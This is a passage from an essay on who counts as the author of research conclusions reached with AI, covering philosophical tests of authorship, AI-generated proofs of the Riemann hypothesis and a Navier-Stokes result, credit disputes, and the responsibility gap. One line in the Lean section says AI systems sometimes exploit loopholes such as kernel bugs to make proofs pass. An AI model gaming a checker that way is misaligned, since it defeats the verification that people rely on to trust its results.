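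Some of these functions don't fail for AI models. People keep track of how often particular models are wrong, and they take some models more seriously than others as a result. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, suggest giving each AI research agent a unique identifier, so that scientists can link its use to particular errors or biases. They compare the identifier to the serial number on an electron microscope and deny that it would make the agent an author. The functions that do fail need somebody to blame, question or compensate, so this argument depends more on responsibility than on intentions.

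Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think ChatGPT already has beliefs, goals and plans. Floridi and Jeff Sanders allow that a system can be a more limited kind of agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts. Resnik and colleagues describe a near-future agent that works on a project for two weeks, directs robots and other AI agents, hires a few people and drafts the paper. It is more natural to say that this system has a plan than that a chatbot answering one question does. Resnik and colleagues would call it a causal agent, which can make things happen, but not a moral agent, which understands its duties and has its own motivation to carry them out.

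Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, we still wouldn't know whether the assistant was an author, because many agents aren't. The printer who drew the map had beliefs, plans and intentions, but the author was the man who directed the work. Moruzzi adds that an author's intentions must help explain why the work is the kind of work it is. If an assistant with a rich mental life only fetched the papers, as in version 1, it would have no more claim to the conclusion than a librarian would.

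### Answering for the paper

In practice, journals test whether a contributor can take responsibility for the work, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) excludes AI tools from authorship because they cannot. The fourth authorship criterion of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires every author to agree to be accountable "for all aspects of the work" by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it.

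Levy objects that human authors often can't meet this requirement either, whether they are data analysts who barely follow the hypothesis or members of a very large collaboration. In an earlier version of the argument, in *AI Authorship*, Levy concludes that it seems arbitrary to hold machines to a requirement we don't apply to people.

Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson, in an article discussed on the Ethics Blog, find three possible readings of the ICMJE's fourth criterion. The ICMJE may have meant only that authors must be able to make sure somebody checks every part, even if they can't vouch for every part themselves. Levy thinks this requirement is too weak, because a research coordinator who had no part in the study could arrange the checks better than most of its authors.

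Levy sees three possible solutions. Journals could drop responsibility as a criterion, in which case some AIs would already qualify as authors. They could enforce the rule as written, but many people would then lose their authorship, perhaps receiving a lesser "authorship-lite" instead. Or they could require each author to take responsibility only for their own contribution. He notes that this last option would change current practice least and would still exclude AIs.

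Helgesson and William Bülow reply that the last option is what the rule means. On their reading, authors answer for the part they are competent to judge, and if they suspect a fault elsewhere, they must raise it and help to have it investigated. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (2026) takes a similar position but adds that at least some authors must make sure that someone resolves questions about any part of the work. This is a good answer to Levy because the data analyst can be an author without understanding the whole paper, and readers still have somebody to ask about the analysis.

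Resnik and colleagues reply differently. They point out that someone has to be responsible when data are flawed or images look fabricated. This shows that every paper needs a responsible person, but not that every author has to be one, which is what Levy denies. Their better argument is that authors must consent to publication and that only a moral agent can give valid consent.

In the 2023 *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, bioethics editors admit that their argument for excluding AI from authorship may seem to settle the question "by sheer stipulation", since it reserves authorship for members of the moral community even if AI can write just as well.

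The local version of the rule also works less well for an AI than for a team, because in version 3 the AI weighed the trials and can't answer for how it did so. Journals solve this by making the human responsible for whatever the AI did, but taking responsibility for something is not the same as having done it. Resnik and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The parent may have to answer for the plate, but the child broke it. Similarly, a researcher who signs the paper becomes answerable for how the trials were weighed, but that doesn't make the weighing their work.

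### Defending each claim

Mirończuk applies authorial warrant to each claim rather than to the whole paper. A contributor passes the practical test if they can reconstruct the reasoning behind the claim without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. They don't need to be able to produce the result from scratch, so a researcher can have warrant for a calculation that would have taken them ten years by hand.

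Whether someone keeps warrant depends on what they delegate. Routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, doesn't usually affect the substance of a judgment. In cognitive delegation, a researcher uses a model's output to decide which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. Mirończuk permits this too, as long as the researcher evaluates the output in a way that suits the task, for example by checking sources, running tests or comparing alternative interpretations.

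The same request can be routine or cognitive delegation, depending on how the researcher uses the answer. Suppose they ask the assistant for papers on the four-day week. This is routine if they judge each paper themselves, don't assume the list is complete, and search in other ways where completeness matters. But if they treat the list as all the evidence, the assistant has decided which trials count. So even version 1, which looks harmless, can involve cognitive delegation, and the screening in version 2 always does, although it sounds clerical.

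Mirończuk suggests a question for each kind of task. For an analysis, researchers should ask whether they can explain the procedure, and for a search, whether they know why this literature matters. For the framing of the study, they should ask "Is this still my research question?", and in version 4 the research question was never the researcher's own.

*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* sets out a related condition in symbols. For a claim *g*, *O*(*g*) runs from 0, if humans did all the work of producing it, to 1, if language models did. *V*(*g*) is 1 if humans have completed the checks that the claim needs, *P*(*g*) is 1 if someone presents the claim as warranted, and *R*(*g*) is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it. The condition is:

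*P*(*g*) = 1 ⟹ *V*(*g*) = 1 and *R*(*g*) ≠ ∅, for every value of *O*(*g*).

So nobody may present a claim as warranted unless humans have completed the checks and at least one person takes responsibility, regardless of how much of the work the machine did. The paper also requires the researcher to keep effective control throughout, including over how to frame the problem, so version 4 would fail however carefully the researcher checked the result.

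This is a sensible rule about when a researcher may publish a claim, but meeting it doesn't make the researcher the claim's author. A good biology teacher can explain the theory of natural selection, justify it and defend it against objections, but Darwin and Wallace are still its authors. Being able to justify a claim isn't strictly necessary for authorship either. A retired mathematician who can no longer follow a proof she published at twenty-five is still the person who found it.

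Mirończuk also denies that a model can have warrant, because it can't understand, justify or defend claims. This is doubtful for current models, which often defend a claim quite well when a user challenges it. Mirończuk's other reason for excluding models from authorship, that they are not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility, is about answerability. Warrant is more useful for testing the human than the model.

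### The tests side by side

The table below shows how each helper does on each test for authorship of the conclusion, not of the text. The search engine returns a list of links. The statistician chooses the methods for someone else's study and analyses the data. The ghostwriter writes up a conclusion that the client has already reached.

| Helper | Contribution | Conception and control | Agency | Answerability | Warrant |
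|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | No | No | No | No | No |
| Statistician | Yes | Of the analysis | Yes | For the analysis | For the analysis |
| Ghostwriter | Only to the text | No | Yes | Could, but the client does | Sometimes |
| Assistant, version 1 | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Assistant, version 2 | Borderline | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Assistant, version 3 | Yes | Of the weighing and inference | Disputed | No | Disputed |
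| Assistant, version 4 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed |

The tests agree about the search engine but about very little else. The statistician and the version 3 assistant both make a contribution that would earn a person co-authorship, but only the statistician can take responsibility for it. The ghostwriter is a full agent and may understand the argument better than the client does, but had no part in reaching the conclusion. Levy cites Quill Kukla's observation that ghostwriters sometimes seem at least as well placed as a paper's official authors to take responsibility for it.

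The agency and answerability tests give the same result for the assistant in all four versions, since it is the same kind of thing whether it fetches papers or runs the whole study. They may explain why an AI can't be an author, but to determine when the researcher has stopped using it as a mere tool, we have to apply them to the researcher too.

| Researcher | Contribution | Conception and control | Agency | Answerability | Warrant |
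|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the inference, but not for unchecked screening |
| Version 3 | The question and some checks | Of the question | Yes | Yes | For the trials they checked |
| Version 4 | Approval only | No | Yes | Yes | Only after serious study |

The researcher is answerable in every version because they signed the paper. So "a human takes full responsibility" is an uninformative statement about a study, because it is equally true of a researcher who read every trial and one who glanced at the abstract. The versions differ in the researcher's contribution, control and warrant, which all fall sharply between version 2 and version 3, when the assistant starts to draw the conclusion.

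### Whether authorship is the right question

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue, more radically, that asking who the author is hides the questions that matter. In *Authorship After Generative AI*, Uebel and Hamamra (2026) make the related historical argument that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, which the idea of the solitary author hides. Moruzzi cites Michel Foucault's claim that texts acquired real authors when their writers became liable to punishment. She also stresses that decisions about who counts as an author affect who gets seen and rewarded.

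Coeckelbergh's own account of responsibility suggests better questions. As Moruzzi describes it, people are responsible to those whom their actions affect, who are entitled to ask why. Suppose a firm cuts its working week because of the study, and sales fall. Its staff have little reason to care whether the assistant was a co-author, but they may care a great deal whether it left out the one trial in which output fell, whether anybody checked, and who will correct the paper.

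Pennock's proposal partly answers these questions. He would replace the list of authors with something like film credits, which name each person's role, such as "Statistician", and would cite AI the way a film credits its Panavision equipment. The comparison suits version 1 well enough. It doesn't suit version 3, because the assistant decided which trials mattered most, and a camera doesn't make comparable decisions, such as which scenes to cut.

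Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right that deciding who the author is doesn't answer these questions. But we still need the notion of authorship. The firm's staff use an author's name to know whom to ask, and an examiner deciding whether to award a doctorate needs to know both who reached the conclusion and who will answer for it.

### Losing an author without gaining one

If the researcher is not the author of a conclusion, it does not follow that the assistant is. Copyright law has already rejected this kind of inference. A federal appeals court found that a wildflower installation in Chicago lacked the authorship that copyright requires, without treating the flowers as its author. The court reasoned that natural forces had determined the installation's form more than the artist's planting design had.

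Courts have treated AI in the same way. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. Moruzzi concludes that the image has no author. A work can also have an author for only some of its parts. In *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, the human authored the text and the layout but not the raw images.

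Version 4 is the clearest example in research of a conclusion with no author, at least if the researcher only glances at the abstract. They didn't choose the question, find the answer or learn to defend it, so their only claim to authorship is their signature. The assistant did all the work but can't take responsibility for it. The conclusion would have an author only if we dropped responsibility as a condition, as Levy's first option would.

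The argument that Professor Jones is an author doesn't extend to the researcher in version 4, who contributed neither the words nor the idea. Earp, one of the philosophers behind that argument, asks in *Doing ethics with AI* whether someone who only prompts a model could count as the senior author. Perhaps they could, if the prompt contained the idea, as Jones's did.

Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem. They would require people to contribute more from the start rather than name the AI as an author. Where that hasn't happened, a person might still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment, though they admit that adding human work afterwards is less than ideal. An audit could justify the researcher in accepting the conclusion, and a new interpretation would be the researcher's own, but neither would mean that the researcher had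 reached the original conclusion.

Schuklenk calls authorless papers a pseudo-problem, because reviewers often judge a manuscript without knowing who wrote it and a journal needs only a guarantor. This is a reasonable view for an editor. It gives journals a reason not to worry about missing authors, but it doesn't show that the guarantor is an author.

Version 3 is less extreme. The researcher chose the question and checked some of the work, but did not reach the conclusion alone. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) handles cases like this by judging each claim to a role separately. The same contribution can justify someone's claim to have edited a work but not a claim to be its sole creator. The researcher in version 3 could fairly claim to have designed and partly checked the study.

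The researcher in version 4 could still spend a week reading the trials and testing the assistant's reasoning. They might then understand the conclusion as well as anyone and be entitled to assert it as true. "Reporter", the term Ryan (2026) offers in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, would describe them better than "author", because a reporter who has checked a story thoroughly can vouch for it without claiming to have made the discovery.

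## AI-generated mathematical proofs as a test of authorship

The researcher in version 4 would need a week of hard reading before they could properly assert the conclusion. In mathematics, a computer can do the checking instead, so a person can be almost certain that a theorem is true without having found, read or understood the proof. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced such proofs for some of the subject's most famous problems, and mathematicians are still arguing about who deserves the credit.

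### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of words and symbols, and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formal proofs have so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

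Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem as code and supplies a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Georges Gonthier's 2005 check of the four-colour theorem worked on the same principle.

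The kernel verifies that the proof proves the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of counting numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone could therefore prove that *a* − *b* is never negative when *a* and *b* are counting numbers. The proof would be valid, but a reader who took the minus sign in its usual sense would believe something false.

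The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to test an AI-written proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). As summarised by Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, he asks four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

The fourth question is reasonable, since Lean has had such a bug and AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes, but more people may go wrong on the third. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage from Buzzard's post, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main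 theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis

When *s* is greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of these zeros help mathematicians estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

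On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He released it only as Lean code, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

A person can find out what the code proves much faster than that. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim. One gives the formal statements, and the other proves them by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. Readers also didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude to state the hypothesis correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of it for Mathlib before anyone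 had a proof that might have tempted them to adjust the wording.

A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

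Individual mathematicians also checked the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published his in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the checks. This would be circular if Claude Code had judged the proof, but the checking programs determined the results, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the process. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. We can be more confident in this theorem than in many whose proofs referees have read line by line.

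Mathematicians have made much less progress in explaining the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. In it, Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check. Reading it at one line a second would take about a day, and that is too fast for anyone to follow number theory.

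A rival draft has the opposite problem, because Alessandro Maria Masullo can presumably explain its ideas but has yet to show that they add up to a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page attempt to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Masullo says that it is far from ready, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems.

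### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes the collaboration. The work started from a toy setting, a simpler problem in which two quite different ideas, one of them already new, worked together. Alpöge says that he had Claude and himself trying to combine these ideas, and that he guided the work to the right situation for doing so. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

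Alpöge gives one example and says there were tens. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A proof by Sergei Stepanov relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. For instance, (*x* − 1)³ vanishes three times at *x* = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Alpöge compares the search for one to trying to differentiate them. He and Claude looked at chains of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. For a weighted sum over the prime powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, but he also asks what else the length could have been.

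If this account is right, Alpöge chose both the question and the line of attack, so he did more than the researcher in version 3, who chose the question and left the assistant to find the answer. But he didn't have a definite idea of the finished proof, which patent law would require of an inventor, and much of what was missing came from Claude. The account is one person's recollection, and he works for the company that sells Claude, which gives him a reason to overstate its part. But a mathematician has at least as much reason to exaggerate his own part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge plays his down.

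The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks many people have given the AI too much credit. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that "a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts" drove the process over months, and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He also compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess, as a feat of brute force that didn't generalise. These two claims are in tension, because a proof that owed more to brute force would owe less to anyone's instincts.

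Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he makes his argument without reference to Alpöge's instincts. He treats the proof as a milestone in what AI can do, and expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively.

Some earlier results suggest that the human can matter very little. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude found a new result about the zeta function in August 2026 as an unintended by-product of a request. It offered to write this up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. But Claude did not manage to prove the Riemann hypothesis on that occasion, which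 gives Marcus some support, although the models and the known mathematics could have improved in the three months that followed.

Marcus is right that Alpöge guided the work. It is harder to say whether Claude would have failed without him, because nobody has run that experiment. The answer would matter less for authorship than both sides seem to think. If a later model proved the hypothesis from a single prompt, Alpöge would still have chosen the setting in which this proof worked. And if the proof did depend on him, that wouldn't make Claude's ideas his, because a study can depend on something, such as its electricity supply, that has no claim to authorship.

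### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", forming a singularity where the equations break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a blow-up can happen.

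Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 autonomous AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model unavailable to the public. The agents took 88 hours, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 025*. A Korean news report by 홍 (2026), *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*, adds that they exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Lean verified the result.

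The day before, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had released results on closely related equations. They showed, among other things, that a fluid with no viscosity can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. They used several language models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster says the basic idea came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rougher forces, and not from Alpöge, himself or a model. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received the most horrendous he had ever read, and apologised for the quality of the papers he and Alpöge released.

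Buckmaster says OpenAI began working on the problem after hearing about their progress. OpenAI's proof also used a smooth outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He says OpenAI staff first told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement, but later in the conversation he learned that a whole team had worked on it and had given the model easier problems first. He also says they proposed that he write up the Navier–Stokes result alone, acknowledging OpenAI's model and leaving out Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Buckmaster refused. He had kept his drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on them. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

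OpenAI presents the proof as its own system's work and, as 홍 reports, denies having had access to Buckmaster's research. *数学在被毁灭？* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) reports that the company accepts that it cannot completely rule out an indirect role for user data in training the model. The article adds that OpenAI has no plans to claim the prize. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI also offered to say that he and Alpöge deserved the prize if it published after them.

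Much of both versions could be true. OpenAI could have started work because of a rumour, without reading anybody's drafts. But even a rumour can be useful, because people who know that rivals have made progress by a particular route can direct 10,000 agents to try it. If OpenAI's mathematicians did this, part of the conception came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, and through them from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The role of training data is harder to settle, because a model can absorb an idea from a draft without anyone at the company knowing. OpenAI's staff could therefore sincerely deny copying anything and still be wrong about where the idea came from.

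Lean can't settle who deserves credit for a proof. Torres reports the mathematician Olga Holtz's observation that verification establishes correctness but not scientific credit, or whether the process of discovery was fair. Mathematicians do use Lean in disputes about priority. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes it as a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up so that others can follow it. A time-stamp shows who had a correct proof by a certain date, but two people can hold correct proofs even if one of them got the main idea from the other. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, so even the answer to who solved the problem best has since changed.

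Two other mathematicians, Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, have a similar complaint about OpenAI's proof, announced in August, that a "non-sofic" group exists. According to Torres, they believe that the company's model Astra absorbed their ChatGPT discussions of Gromov's soficity conjecture, the group theory problem that the proof concerns. Even if they are right, a proof checker could not have detected this, because a proof's validity does not depend on whom it acknowledges.

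### What a proof is for

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a joint declaration. One of them, Terence Tao, published it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists argue that solving famous problems is only a means to understanding, but that AI companies treat it as a benchmark. In the past, a solution was a sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. They complain that companies now rush to announce solutions without leaving time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, and that this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

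Stanislav Smirnov, another signatory, told China Newsweek that friends had compared mathematicians who complain about AI to labourers complaining about an excavator. He replied that the right comparison is an archaeological dig, where an excavator is faster but may destroy what people are digging for.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. When he was about eleven, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between powers that helped him years later. He objects that some mathematicians, including himself, want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell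 them that their temperament is wrong.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb, and it may similarly take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the people who classified the groups could each explain some of the work, like Hardwig's 99 physicists, while mathematicians interpreting an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to start with parts that perhaps nobody has ever understood.

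The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far sided mostly with the medallists. In its statement of 4 December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), it calls the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance, but expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute acknowledges that it wrote its prize rules when formal verification was far less developed. It still defends their principles, which it says concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

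This doesn't mean that the institute doubts the proof or that the winner has to be the first person to understand it. If Rubinstein or someone else eventually explains the whole argument, mathematicians would understand the proof, but the institute would still have to decide whether the prize belonged to the people who found it, the people who explained it or nobody.

### Who did what

The table applies the relations that make up authorship to the Riemann proof and to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

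| | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Who originated it | Alpöge chose the line of attack; Claude supplied much of the argument | OpenAI's agents, under its mathematicians; any debt to Buckmaster and Alpöge is in dispute |
| Who can defend it | Many people can defend its correctness; nobody has yet explained all of it | OpenAI can cite the Lean check; mathematicians are still analysing the ideas |
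| Who endorsed it | Alpöge, then the Lean and Mathlib communities | OpenAI |
| Who gets the credit | Mostly Alpöge, sometimes jointly with Claude | In dispute; OpenAI does not plan to claim the prize |

Warrant is the hardest row to fill in because someone can challenge a theorem by asking either how we know it is true or why it is true. Anyone who has run the checkers can answer the first question for the Riemann hypothesis, even if they know no number theory. For the second, Alpöge can explain why he chose the toy setting, and Rubinstein can explain part of the route from the main inequality, but neither has published an answer that covers the whole argument. Appel and Haken were in a stronger position with the four-colour theorem.

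Alpöge easily passes one half of Mirończuk's test for warrant, because his justification comes from several independent checkers rather than from Claude. That entitles him to endorse the theorem. It is less clear that he could reconstruct the reasoning in all 17 million lines, and most mathematicians consider the reasoning the interesting part.

There is no settled practice for assigning credit. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated only Alpöge. In Marcus's headline, Alpöge solves the problem with Claude's help, while Mowshowitz's headline names Claude first. In a headline that Torres lists, the blogger and computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited the proof to "the stochastic parrots", a dismissive nickname for language models, and did not mention Alpöge.

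#### Crediting only what AI could not do

Guo has proposed crediting people only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce. The proposal is attractive for theorems that come from a single prompt. If anyone with a subscription to the same AI tool could have got the proof in an afternoon, the person who typed the question deserves little credit for it.

The rule works badly for the larger cases. OpenAI proved the Navier–Stokes result with an unreleased model and 10,000 agents, which no standard tool could have matched at the time. Under the rule, OpenAI would get full credit for having a better system, whatever its mathematicians contributed. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might lose credit because a model with access to their papers can reproduce their ideas. A fair test would need a model with no exposure to the work, which gets harder to find once the work is well known.

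Credit under this rule would also shrink as the tools improve, unless everyone agreed to judge each contribution by the tools of its day. Even then, the people who now have to make sense of the Riemann proof would get little credit, although the medallists and the Clay Institute value that work most. Sernau's team shortened the proof with Claude, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems, so it would be hard to tell how much of either contribution was beyond a standard tool.

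The alternative is to credit people for what they contributed, even if a machine could have done it. Mathematicians already treat each other this way. Nobody loses credit for a theorem because a colleague would probably have proved it a month later. On this view, Alpöge keeps the credit for his approach even if next year's models could find it unaided, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa keep theirs however many models have read their papers. But this requires knowing who contributed what, which is difficult. The timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a competitor's work is also part of this proof's history. For Navier–Stokes, the equivalent record would include 2.7 million messages between agents, and even those might not show what the model had learned in training.

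## Responsibility and credit for conclusions reached with AI

Deciding who deserves credit for a proof can mean tracing an idea through millions of messages between AI agents. Responsibility for correcting a mistake seems easier to assign, because somebody put their name on the paper. If the assistant in the four-day week study misreads a trial and the researcher publishes the mistake, readers will expect the researcher to correct it. It is less clear whether the researcher deserves all the blame, or any of it if they had no way of noticing the mistake.

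### Whether outsourcing reduces responsibility

Gubka and colleagues argue that a researcher who outsources epistemic work remains just as responsible for mistakes. Their argument concerns enhancements that connect people to AI, such as neural implants. They add that the group that designed, marketed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share the responsibility.

1. A researcher who reports a result invites other people to rely on it.
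2. Anyone who does this is responsible for mistakes in the result, however they produced it.
3. Outsourcing changes how the researcher produced the result, but the researcher still reports it.
4. So outsourcing does not reduce the researcher's responsibility for mistakes.

The claim about sharing responsibility also assumes that a developer can contribute to a mistake, for instance by advertising that its assistant never misses a study, and that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to divide up. If a doctor prescribes a dangerous dose and a pharmacist carelessly dispenses it, the pharmacist's failure doesn't make the doctor less responsible.

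The best test of premise 2 is an error the researcher could not have found. Suppose the assistant searches an archive of company reports that the researcher has no permission to open. The researcher first tries it on fifty reports they already know about, and it finds all fifty. But a fault makes it skip the only report of a trial in which output fell, and no other index lists that report, so the researcher publishes a false conclusion.

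When somebody discovers the missing trial, the researcher still has to correct the paper and explain why they trusted the search. But they have a good explanation, and blaming them would be unreasonable. Premise 2 is true if "responsible" means having to explain and correct the result, but false if it means deserving blame.

The conclusion still mostly holds. A researcher who searched by hand and missed the report through no fault of their own wouldn't deserve blame either, so outsourcing the search has not lowered the standard. But it does seem to create a loophole, because the less a researcher can see of the assistant's work, the more errors they can truthfully say they could not have found.

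### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that some machines leave nobody to hold responsible. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary product, either the user or the maker has control. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

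Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from video which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and wrote it correctly, but the decision that led the vehicle into the hole depended on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either person responsible, because neither had enough control.

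In another of Matthias's examples, one closer to research, a program diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms, which can seriously harm patients. An expert could take responsibility by verifying every diagnosis, but he points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available.

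Most people who use a research assistant are in a different position, because they could read the trials themselves and use the assistant to save time. If they skip a check they could have made, they give up control they had. A responsibility gap is more plausible for results like the archive search, which the researcher cannot check.

A common reply is that whoever decided to delegate is responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible, could weigh the risk and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann think this is enough to make the driver responsible. On this view, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible if it kills civilians, even if nobody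 could have predicted the weapon's particular decision.

This reply closes most of the loophole. The researcher doesn't know which sentence of the assistant's answer will be wrong, but they know that assistants sometimes misread or miss papers. Relying on a search that nobody can check is also a decision, and they may deserve blame for it if a search they could check was available.

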